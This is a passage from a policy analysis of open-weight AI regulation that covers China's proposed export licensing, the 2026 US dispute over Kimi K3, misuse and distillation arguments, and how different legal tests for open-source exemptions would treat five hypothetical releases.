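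The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints and source code. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the highest estimates were about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build mixture-of-experts models, which take little compute to train for their size, so a compute threshold alone would have missed China's largest models by parameter count.

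The top-ten condition is much vaguer. A model could qualify on usage, safety or training efficiency as well as overall performance, and the draft doesn't name the rankings that count. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* gives the example of DeepInfer, a program for running models efficiently that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but it supports one that was first on a popular usage ranking, so it might need a licence.

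For technology that meets one of the conditions, the treatment would depend on how it reaches people abroad:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Weights licensed to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

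It is not yet clear whether developers would have to wait for an automatic licence before releasing a model. A ministry spokesperson implied that they could report a release and go ahead immediately. Colville points out that China already issues automatic licences for imports of goods, usually within ten working days, but has no established procedure for technology. He expects officials to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, although they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one. Some models would not qualify, because the draft would forbid exporting AI for certain attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or exporting models trained on the state's most sensitive data.

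Part of this is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says registration covers licensing weights for use abroad and warns companies not to assume that the planned relief for open source already applies. Whether a free upload needs registering is less clear. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of registration as unsettled. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as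 a proposal.

The rules would matter to the consortium if a Chinese university joined. The large model is at a fifth of the parameter threshold for the licence and about half the compute threshold, but it might rank in the top ten for something. The ministries plan automatic licences for joint research across borders. If each checkpoint needed a separate ten-day licence, though, the members abroad would always be testing a model that was two weeks old. The foundation should settle this with the university before training starts.

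### The dispute over Kimi K3

According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but by 17 June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for website programming within a day, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about the risks of AI.

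US officials reacted within days, and by 20 July they were discussing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Then Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

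Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 27 July the letter had 77 signers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although OpenAI had been warning Washington about open models days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

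Anthropic answered on 27 July with a post by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company has never advocated banning open-weight models as a category. It wants governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The administration had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry protested, the administration retreated and concentrated on making American models more competitive. In August it left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme.

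Officials did act on computing power, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Those companies had used such centres to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

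The rule may slow Chinese open releases more than anything officials discussed in July, even though it doesn't mention open weights. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. These are anonymous accounts from companies with reasons to complain, so the length of the delays is uncertain.

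Chinese developers also became more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. The proposed ban may have prompted these changes, but Alibaba could also have wanted more paying customers.

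### Misuse and defence

Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, and the letter's signers admit that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree about whether more people would use the weights for defence or attack.

The letter argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the first argument. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and because it ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no sensitive data had to go to another company.

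Amodei thinks biology may be different. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Giving defenders the same model wouldn't close that gap. He proposes testing models before release to settle such questions. Release may not be safe for cybersecurity either. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

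The letter's analogy with open-source software is also weaker here, because a software fix protects everyone who installs it, but someone misusing a model would keep the old weights.

Anthropic and the signers are therefore closer than the headlines suggested, but they still differ on testing. The signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants mandatory tests before anyone has been harmed. If a model failed a test and its developer couldn't fix it, the developer presumably couldn't publish the weights, so mandatory testing could amount to a ban on particular open models. It would also be hard to apply to Moonshot, which could publish from Beijing without US approval.

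### Copying closed models

Kratsios and Bessent based their case mostly on distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance.

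Even if all the accusations are true, they are a poor reason to restrict open weights in general. A developer can distil a closed model by sending it questions, whether or not the developer later publishes its own model. The letter treats distillation as a normal technique and calls for targeted legal action against unlawful copying. One of Reuters' sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which is some evidence that targeted measures work.

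### Dependence

Another worry is that the world will come to depend on Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares them to Huawei's telecoms business and argues that China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and gains from the dependence. According to National Law Review, Chinese models already account for roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

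A hospital that has downloaded a Chinese open model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. It depends on China only for the next version and any related paid services. Users of a closed American model depend on the United States for the current version too, as Anthropic's customers abroad found out in June. President Emmanuel Macron complained at that month's G7 summit that Washington could "turn off the switch". Beijing has since shown that it could cut off future models, as Thorbecke also argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. A government worried about either country is probably safest with a capable open model from somewhere else, such as Apertus.

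### Competition and interests

The signers argue that open models keep prices down and stop a few companies from controlling the technology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules that keep smaller rivals out. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but makes a similar objection. It adds that restrictions wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

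Like Anthropic and Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have money at stake. OpenAI, like Anthropic, was planning to list on the stock market, and Microsoft and Google rent out servers on which people run open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. That may be true of the lobbying, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about biology.

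### What a ban would have to prohibit

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, written with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A legislator would have to choose which act to prohibit, and each choice would reach different people:

| Prohibited act | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
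| Publishing weights | American developers, including volunteers | Developers abroad |
| Hosting them | Hugging Face, cloud companies and their customers | People who download from foreign sites |
| Downloading them | In theory, everyone in the country | Anyone who already has a copy or hides the download |
| Using them commercially | Law-abiding American businesses | Criminals, hobbyists and foreign companies |
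| Dealing with named developers | Companies that supply or pay those developers | People who use their published models without contacting them |
| Using them in government | Federal agencies and perhaps contractors | Everybody else |

A ban on commercial use would be the easiest to enforce, because companies have auditors and lawyers, but it would do the least to reduce misuse. Amodei opposes it for that reason, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The ban would work better to reduce dependence on China or penalize distillation, because Chinese developers would lose American users.

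The effect of a hosting ban would depend on the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5,600 gigabytes, 70 times as much as the consortium's small model. Hardly anyone can run a model that big without renting servers, so a ban on American hosts would stop most Americans from using it, though a criminal group could still rent servers in another country. The ban would have almost no effect on the use of the small model, because people can run it on one good machine.

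The Entity List mainly restricts what people may supply to a listed company, so a listing by itself wouldn't forbid anyone to download a model that the company had already published. Some reports suggest a broader ban, including one from ChinaTechNews that describes a listing as blocking American access to the company's technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it riskier for an American cloud company to work with Moonshot on hosting Kimi K3.

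Every version of a ban also has to specify whether it covers derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. If a ban covered only the originals, a company could avoid it by briefly fine-tuning Qwen. If it covered derivatives, American developers such as Nous Research, which built Hermes 4.3 on a ByteDance model, would have to withdraw their own releases. Officials would also have to work out the origins of thousands of models whose makers often left out even the licence.

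By early December, there was no sign that Washington had adopted any of these bans. A ban on Chinese models alone wouldn't affect the consortium, which trains from scratch. A general ban on hosting capable open weights might remove the large model from Hugging Face, an American company, and leave it legal everywhere else. The foundation can prepare by keeping a second copy on a European site. It shouldn't respond by excluding Americans in the licence, because the small model would lose its open-source exemption in the EU if its licence had a territorial restriction.

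## Choosing where a law should draw the line

A legislator who wants to treat open releases more leniently than commercial products needs a test that officials can apply. The EU's test combines licence, payment and training compute. The American state laws use compute and revenue, and China mostly regulates whoever offers a service to the public. In a comment to the US government, the Abundance Institute (2024) called it "difficult if not impossible" to draw such lines in a principled way, because it expected dozens or even hundreds of degrees of openness.

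Drawing the line is difficult partly because legislators often use one exemption both to spare academics, volunteers and small firms paperwork and to decide whether anyone may publish a model with dangerous abilities. A test that works well for the first purpose can work very badly for the second.

### Five releases to try the tests on

All five cases are hypothetical:

- A university publishes an 8-billion-parameter model with a paper, under Apache 2.0, along with its data and code. Training on 3 trillion tokens took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
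- The example consortium publishes its small model (2.4 × 10^24 FLOP) and its large one (4.8 × 10^25), also with data and code.
- A large firm with billions in revenue publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under Apache 2.0. It keeps the data and code, and sells access to the model on its own servers.
- A start-up with eight staff sells a chat service that runs the consortium's small model. It has trained nothing itself.
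- A laboratory with 60 staff and no product publishes a model with its data and code under the MIT licence. Training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model breaks into computer networks as well as the best closed models do.

### Seven tests and how to get round them

Under a licence test, a model counts as open if its developer lets everyone use, change and pass it on. This is the easiest test to apply because officials only have to read a document. But permission to use a model is worth little to people who can't run it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that companies could publish models too expensive for most people to run, or leave out accompanying tools such as safety filters. According to *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024), the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against such "open-washing".

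A payment test is meant to identify who is doing business, and officials can apply it by checking price lists, contracts and accounts. The EU's version depends mostly on whether people can get the model and run it without giving the provider anything in return. A developer can therefore pass while making money from related services such as hosting, or while giving away this year's model to win customers for the next one. If the law also counted such income, hardly any company that publishes a model would pass.

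A size test is based on the developer's financial resources. Officials can check a company's revenue in its accounts, and a rule on affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the law by publishing through a small subsidiary. Revenue is a poor measure of laboratories funded by investors, which may spend a billion dollars before they sell anything. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, reserves its full licensing scheme for developers above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending.

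A compute test uses the amount of computation used in training as a sign of a model's ability. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. Officials can check the figure against chip records and the cloud company's invoices, or estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. A developer can avoid the test by stopping just under the line or by distilling a larger model. Several modifiers can also each add a little training to the same model without any of them crossing the line.

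A capability test measures the danger directly. An evaluator gives the model hacking or biology tasks, preferably after retraining it as an attacker would. The developer can't easily hide abilities from someone who holds the weights, but a weak evaluator may fail to bring them out. In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended criteria for deciding which models need tests before anyone publishes their weights. Representative Nate Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, uses a capability threshold, which thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* calls "tricky but in theory great".

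Much of the difficulty is in choosing the capability threshold. Interconnects AI opposed a possible American ban on open models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, partly because it expected a new open model to pass that level within six months. A fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models, but one that rises with the leading models allows increasingly dangerous ones. Legislators can reduce this problem by tying the threshold to particular tasks, such as breaking into a defended network without help, instead of to a general score.

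Under a service test, the law covers whoever runs the model for other people. This makes sense because the company that runs a model keeps control of it. Officials can check whether a company offers a service by opening its website and signing up. A company can avoid the test by giving customers a program that runs on their own machines or by letting a separate firm host the model.

A component test depends on which parts of the model the developer has published, so it tracks how much outsiders can inspect and rebuild. It is the hardest test to verify, because a repository can contain thousands of files and still lack the one that makes the training code work. An official would need engineers to try running the release. Without that check, a developer could pass by publishing a lot of material that nobody can use.

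### How the tests treat the five releases

In the table, "spared" means a release counts as open under the test and is exempt from most duties, and "covered" means the full rules apply. The size test has a threshold of $500 million in revenue, and the compute test has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The capability test is based on whether a model's hacking ability is close to that of the best closed models. The component test requires weights, data and code.

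| Test | University | Consortium | Large firm | Start-up host | Highly capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Spared | Spared | Spared | Covered | Spared |
| Payment | Spared | Spared | Depends on whether hosting income counts | Covered | Spared |
| Developer's size | Spared, unless it is a very rich university | Spared | Covered | Spared | Spared |
| Training compute | Spared | Small model spared, large one covered | Spared | Spared | Covered |
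| Measured capability | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared | Covered |
| Service to the public | Spared | Foundation spared, cloud company covered | Covered for the service, not for the weights | Covered | Spared |
| Open components | Spared | Spared | Covered | Covered | Spared |

Any reasonable test for an exemption would cover universities, so a politician who defends an exemption by pointing to academics has given no reason to prefer one test to another.

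The tests give different results for the start-up because some apply to the model and others to the service the company offers. The model is fully open, but the chat service built on it isn't, because nobody can download the start-up's records or its instructions to the model. If a law exempts open models without saying whether it means the model or the service, companies that host open models won't know whether they are exempt.

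The consortium's large model took more than twice as much compute as the dangerous, highly capable one, although its abilities are well behind those of the leading models. No compute threshold can therefore cover the dangerous model without also covering the consortium's. A developer with better methods or data can easily get more ability from less compute.

No single test covers both the large firm with an ordinary model and the laboratory with a highly capable one. Tests based on money, control or secrecy miss the laboratory because it has no customers and publishes everything. Tests based on a model's ability cover the laboratory but not the firm. Legislators who rely on one test therefore have to choose which of the two to leave out.

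### A model of how openness rules change behaviour

A test also changes what developers do. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study this with a game between two players. The *generalist* has built a general-purpose model, and the *specialist* can fine-tune it for a particular field. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public and no restrictions on use). A regulator announces a threshold θ and a penalty p, which the generalist pays if ω is below θ. The penalty stands for the cost of the duties that an open model would escape. The game then has three steps:

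1. The players bargain over δ, the share of revenue that the generalist would get from a fully closed model. The more it opens the model, the less of this share it can collect.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it, from its baseline performance α₀ to a final performance α₁.

Revenue equals final performance. The payoffs are:

- Generalist: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω < θ
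- Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Here ε is the value of a good reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model, which moves from the generalist to the specialist as the model opens. The generalist also pays α₀ω to document and release the model safely, and this cost grows with the model's performance. The specialist's improvements cost more the further they go and the more closed the model is. The specialist's best choice is to improve the model by ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

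The baseline α₀ does not appear in that last formula. Opening a weak model and opening a strong one therefore lead to the same improvement, but the generalist gives up far more with the strong one. The following figures come from putting ε = 0.1, c = 0.01, δ = 0.8 and an openness of 0.5 into the formulas:

| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's improvement | 0.15, or 149% | 0.15, or 15% |
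| Generalist's payoff if it stays closed, before any penalty | 0.079 | 0.79 |
| Generalist's payoff if it opens | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| Penalty needed to make it open | 0.018 | 0.78 |

The strong model is ten times as good as the weak one, but the penalty has to be about 40 times as large.

With the weak model, a rule can leave both players better off. Qiu and colleagues find that without one, the generalist keeps the model almost closed and earns 0.047, while the specialist earns 0.049. If the model were half open and δ were 0.8, they would earn 0.061 and 0.104. They can't reach this result alone because they bargain over δ before the generalist chooses how open to make the model. Once the specialist had agreed to 0.8, the generalist could earn 0.079 by closing the model, so the specialist would not agree. A penalty of 0.02 would make closing the model less profitable than keeping it half open.

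With a strong model, a rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist and encourage more fine-tuning. If the openness threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both extreme, the generalist doesn't release the model at all. Qiu and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust penalties to the model's performance and avoid spending enforcement money on thresholds that nobody will meet.

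In the EU, the "penalty" is mostly the documentation that the open-source exemption waives. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. Saving €400,000 wouldn't persuade a company to openly release a model that earns billions. If the economic model is right, the exemption mainly influences developers of weaker models. It hardly matters to the consortium's choice, because the foundation has no licence income to lose.

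The game has only one generalist and one specialist, so no rival can pressure the generalist by opening its own model. It reduces openness to a single number, although weights and data help a specialist in different ways. The baseline is fixed before the game starts, so the analysis can't show whether a heavy penalty would make companies spend less on training. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, and they acknowledge that a regulator also has to consider safety. Their results are useful for setting an incentive to publish, but not for deciding whether a dangerous model should be public.

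### Why companies give weights away

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate companies' motives for openness by tracking 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many new models other developers built on each one every month. They also rated each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six scores, for weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and running the model elsewhere.

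Models that were more open attracted more developers, but the effect shrank as quality rose. Above a quality score of about 0.43, the paper's formula predicts fewer developers for more open models. The median model scores 0.17 and the best scores 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too big for most people to run themselves, so openness helps those models less.

One study concludes that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost, and that companies make up the difference later. Outside developers find faults, publish data and show what works, and the company can use all of this in its next model. In the study's estimates, 100 more developers are associated with a next model that is 0.05 better on the same scale. Only Qwen clearly gained from openness in the short term.

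The direction is plausible. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company opened its Llama models mainly to win market share and build an ecosystem around them. The "less than half" figure is much shakier. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe what openness costs a company, so they chose the costs that best reproduced the openness they saw. This step assumed a short-term value of 2.5 per developer, but their next step estimated that value at 0.03. Repeating the two steps to make the values match didn't give stable results. The link between developers and better models also rests on only 62 pairs of successive models. The study left out closed models, so it can't explain why a company would choose not to publish.

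The main lesson for legislators is that a payment test can miss commercial releases. A company that earns nothing from a free model today may still be making a commercial investment, as the large firm almost certainly is. The study also suggests that many companies would publish weights without an exemption, so an exemption meant to encourage openness may cover releases that would have happened anyway.

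### Regulating each component separately

In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide AI into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and opening it can help one policy goal while harming another, which they call *differential openness*. They argue that "open or closed" is the wrong question for AI. It comes from ordinary software, where access to the source code mostly settles it.

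For example, the consortium plans to release the data and code for its large model first and the weights later. This lets copyright owners check the data before anyone has received a dangerous model. A law that classifies models only as open or closed would give the foundation no credit for releasing in stages.

Nobel and colleagues also warn that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes a ban look more natural than it should. A government worried about weights may ban the release of everything, including data and code that researchers need. Nobel and colleagues criticise American officials and the EU AI Act for equating openness with public weights.

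The best reply is that a company needs to know its duties before it publishes, and eight sliding scales would make that hard. Even with only three levels per component, there would be 6,561 combinations. Nobel and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and their discussion of liability, competition, intellectual property, trade and government support offers a research agenda instead of rules. Once weights are published, the other seven components also matter much less to safety, because nobody can take the weights back, however well the developer documented its data.

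The complexity is manageable if a law attaches each duty to the component it concerns instead of adding up a score. A duty to explain the training data can depend on the data, and a duty to keep records can fall on whoever runs the service. The EU already does some of this, since an open licence doesn't excuse a provider from the training summary. The criticism of the AI Act is therefore fair for the documentation exemption but not for the whole law.

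### Restructuring to fit an exemption

Yew and colleagues call their subject "avoision", conduct that obeys the words of a law and defeats its purpose. They sort it by what a company is trying to do:

- It can put itself outside the AI Act altogether, for instance by having a person outside the EU read a model's output and send a decision to customers inside it.
- It can fit itself into an exemption, such as those for research or open source.
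- It can move into a category with lighter duties. A company might present a system for schools as a general-purpose model with many uses, because an educational system can be high-risk and bring heavier requirements.

A company could abuse the research exemption by calling product work "research", keeping the results secret, and later letting the data or models leak into its products. Japan similarly killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific whaling. A large company could also open-source its models to attract the best engineers, get unpaid improvements, and make it harder for smaller rivals to charge for theirs.

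The paper acknowledges that there was little evidence of any of this when it was written, soon after the Act's first rules began to apply. Most of its support comes from other areas, such as tax, cars and crops, and often from outside Europe. The Commission has since closed some of the gaps. The paper criticises the Act for not defining an open-source licence, but a month after it appeared at a June 2025 conference, the Commission's guidelines listed which licence terms disqualify a model.

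A stronger reply is that the law is meant to encourage some of this behaviour. If a company drops a restriction from its licence to get the exemption, users gain a right they didn't have, even if the company did it to save on documentation. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, this response counts as success. Restructuring is a problem when the public gets nothing usable in return, or when the exemption removes a safety duty. A legislator can deal with the first problem by requiring that an ordinary developer be able to run the release, and with the second by not exempting open models from safety duties.

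### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would instead give laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating against theft and distillation, in return for regular open releases that have passed independent tests. The institute's *New Policy Memo* lists Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer as the proposal's authors.

The Institute wants a schedule mainly because American open releases are irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and build on Chinese models instead. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American models. The Institute also expects competition between hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing.

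The laboratories do have a legal problem, because existing antitrust protections would only partly cover an agreement to slow down development, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced it when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared.

That article also contains the best objection to the trade. Companies that jointly set safety thresholds influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. If the laboratories helped write the tests for open releases, they could make those tests expensive enough to stop a small rival or a volunteer consortium. The proposal calls for independent evaluators, which helps, but they would also need to set the thresholds independently of the laboratories.

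Under the release condition, a laboratory that wants antitrust protection but doesn't want to help its competitors would gain by publishing the weakest model that counts as "capable". The Institute accepts that a suitable model has to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten existing companies' intellectual property, and it calls this zone narrow. In some years no model may meet these conditions, so a law would have to say whether the laboratory then keeps its protection. If it does, it benefits from failing the tests, and if it doesn't, it has a reason to press the evaluators to approve a risky model.

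*Position* (2025) proposes a compulsory version, in which laboratories would have to release an "analog" of each leading model, a small fraction of its size, after a delay. The paper argues that findings about small models often carry over to larger ones, so this would suit researchers. It would be less useful to businesses, which mainly want a good model to use. It would also avoid most of the argument about dangerous abilities, because the small models would have fewer of them.

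### One rule for paperwork and another for danger

The American testing programme exempts open models regardless of how dangerous they are. According to The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation". That may be a good argument against requiring reports from small developers, but the programme concerns hacking ability, and the highly capable laboratory in the table would escape it simply because its model is open.

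Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they make a "separate business decision" to publish the weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes a similar view. AI Central's *Cui Bono* notes that his other proposals protect Anthropic's investment, but a capability test would apply to the company's own models too.

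Thezvi argues that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model on Hugging Face and deal with catastrophic risks. This is right about releases of highly capable models, unless network defenders can prepare in time. It doesn't count against exempting small developers from documentation requirements, because a university's paperwork has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

A legislator could therefore write two rules, one for paperwork and one for danger. The paperwork rule would depend on the developer's size and whether it runs a service, with a generous exemption for open releases. The danger rule would depend on measured capability, with no exemption for openness or size. Compute would determine only which developers must have their models tested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something close to the danger rule, with release tiers based on "demonstrated safety and contextual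 risk". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives a reason to concentrate the tests on the most capable models, which is that the risks of weaker models are increasingly well understood, while a leading model may have new ones.

Applied to the five cases, the two rules would work like this:

| Release | Paperwork rule | Danger rule |
|---|---|---|
| University | Exempt | No test |
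| Consortium | Exempt, apart from the cloud company's service | Test for the large model, which it should pass |
| Large firm | Full duties | No test |
| Start-up host | Light duties for its service | No test |
| Highly capable model | Exempt | Test, which it would fail |

The EU comes closer to the danger rule than the United States does, because its exemption for open models doesn't cover those that pose systemic risk. But it presumes systemic risk based on training compute, and a good test result counts only if it "manifestly" contradicts that presumption. Under the danger rule, the consortium would take the test, pass it and publish its model without the further duties of a systemic-risk provider.

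The laboratory with 60 staff could not pay for the testing that OpenAI did on gpt-oss, so a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute would have to help. If its model failed the tests, the laboratory could offer access through a server, give the weights to chosen defenders first, or wait until others had fixed the weaknesses that the model exploits. But the laboratory has no product, so it might not have the money to run a server. A ban on publishing would then take away its only way to share its work, so legislators should decide in advance whether to pay for the alternative.
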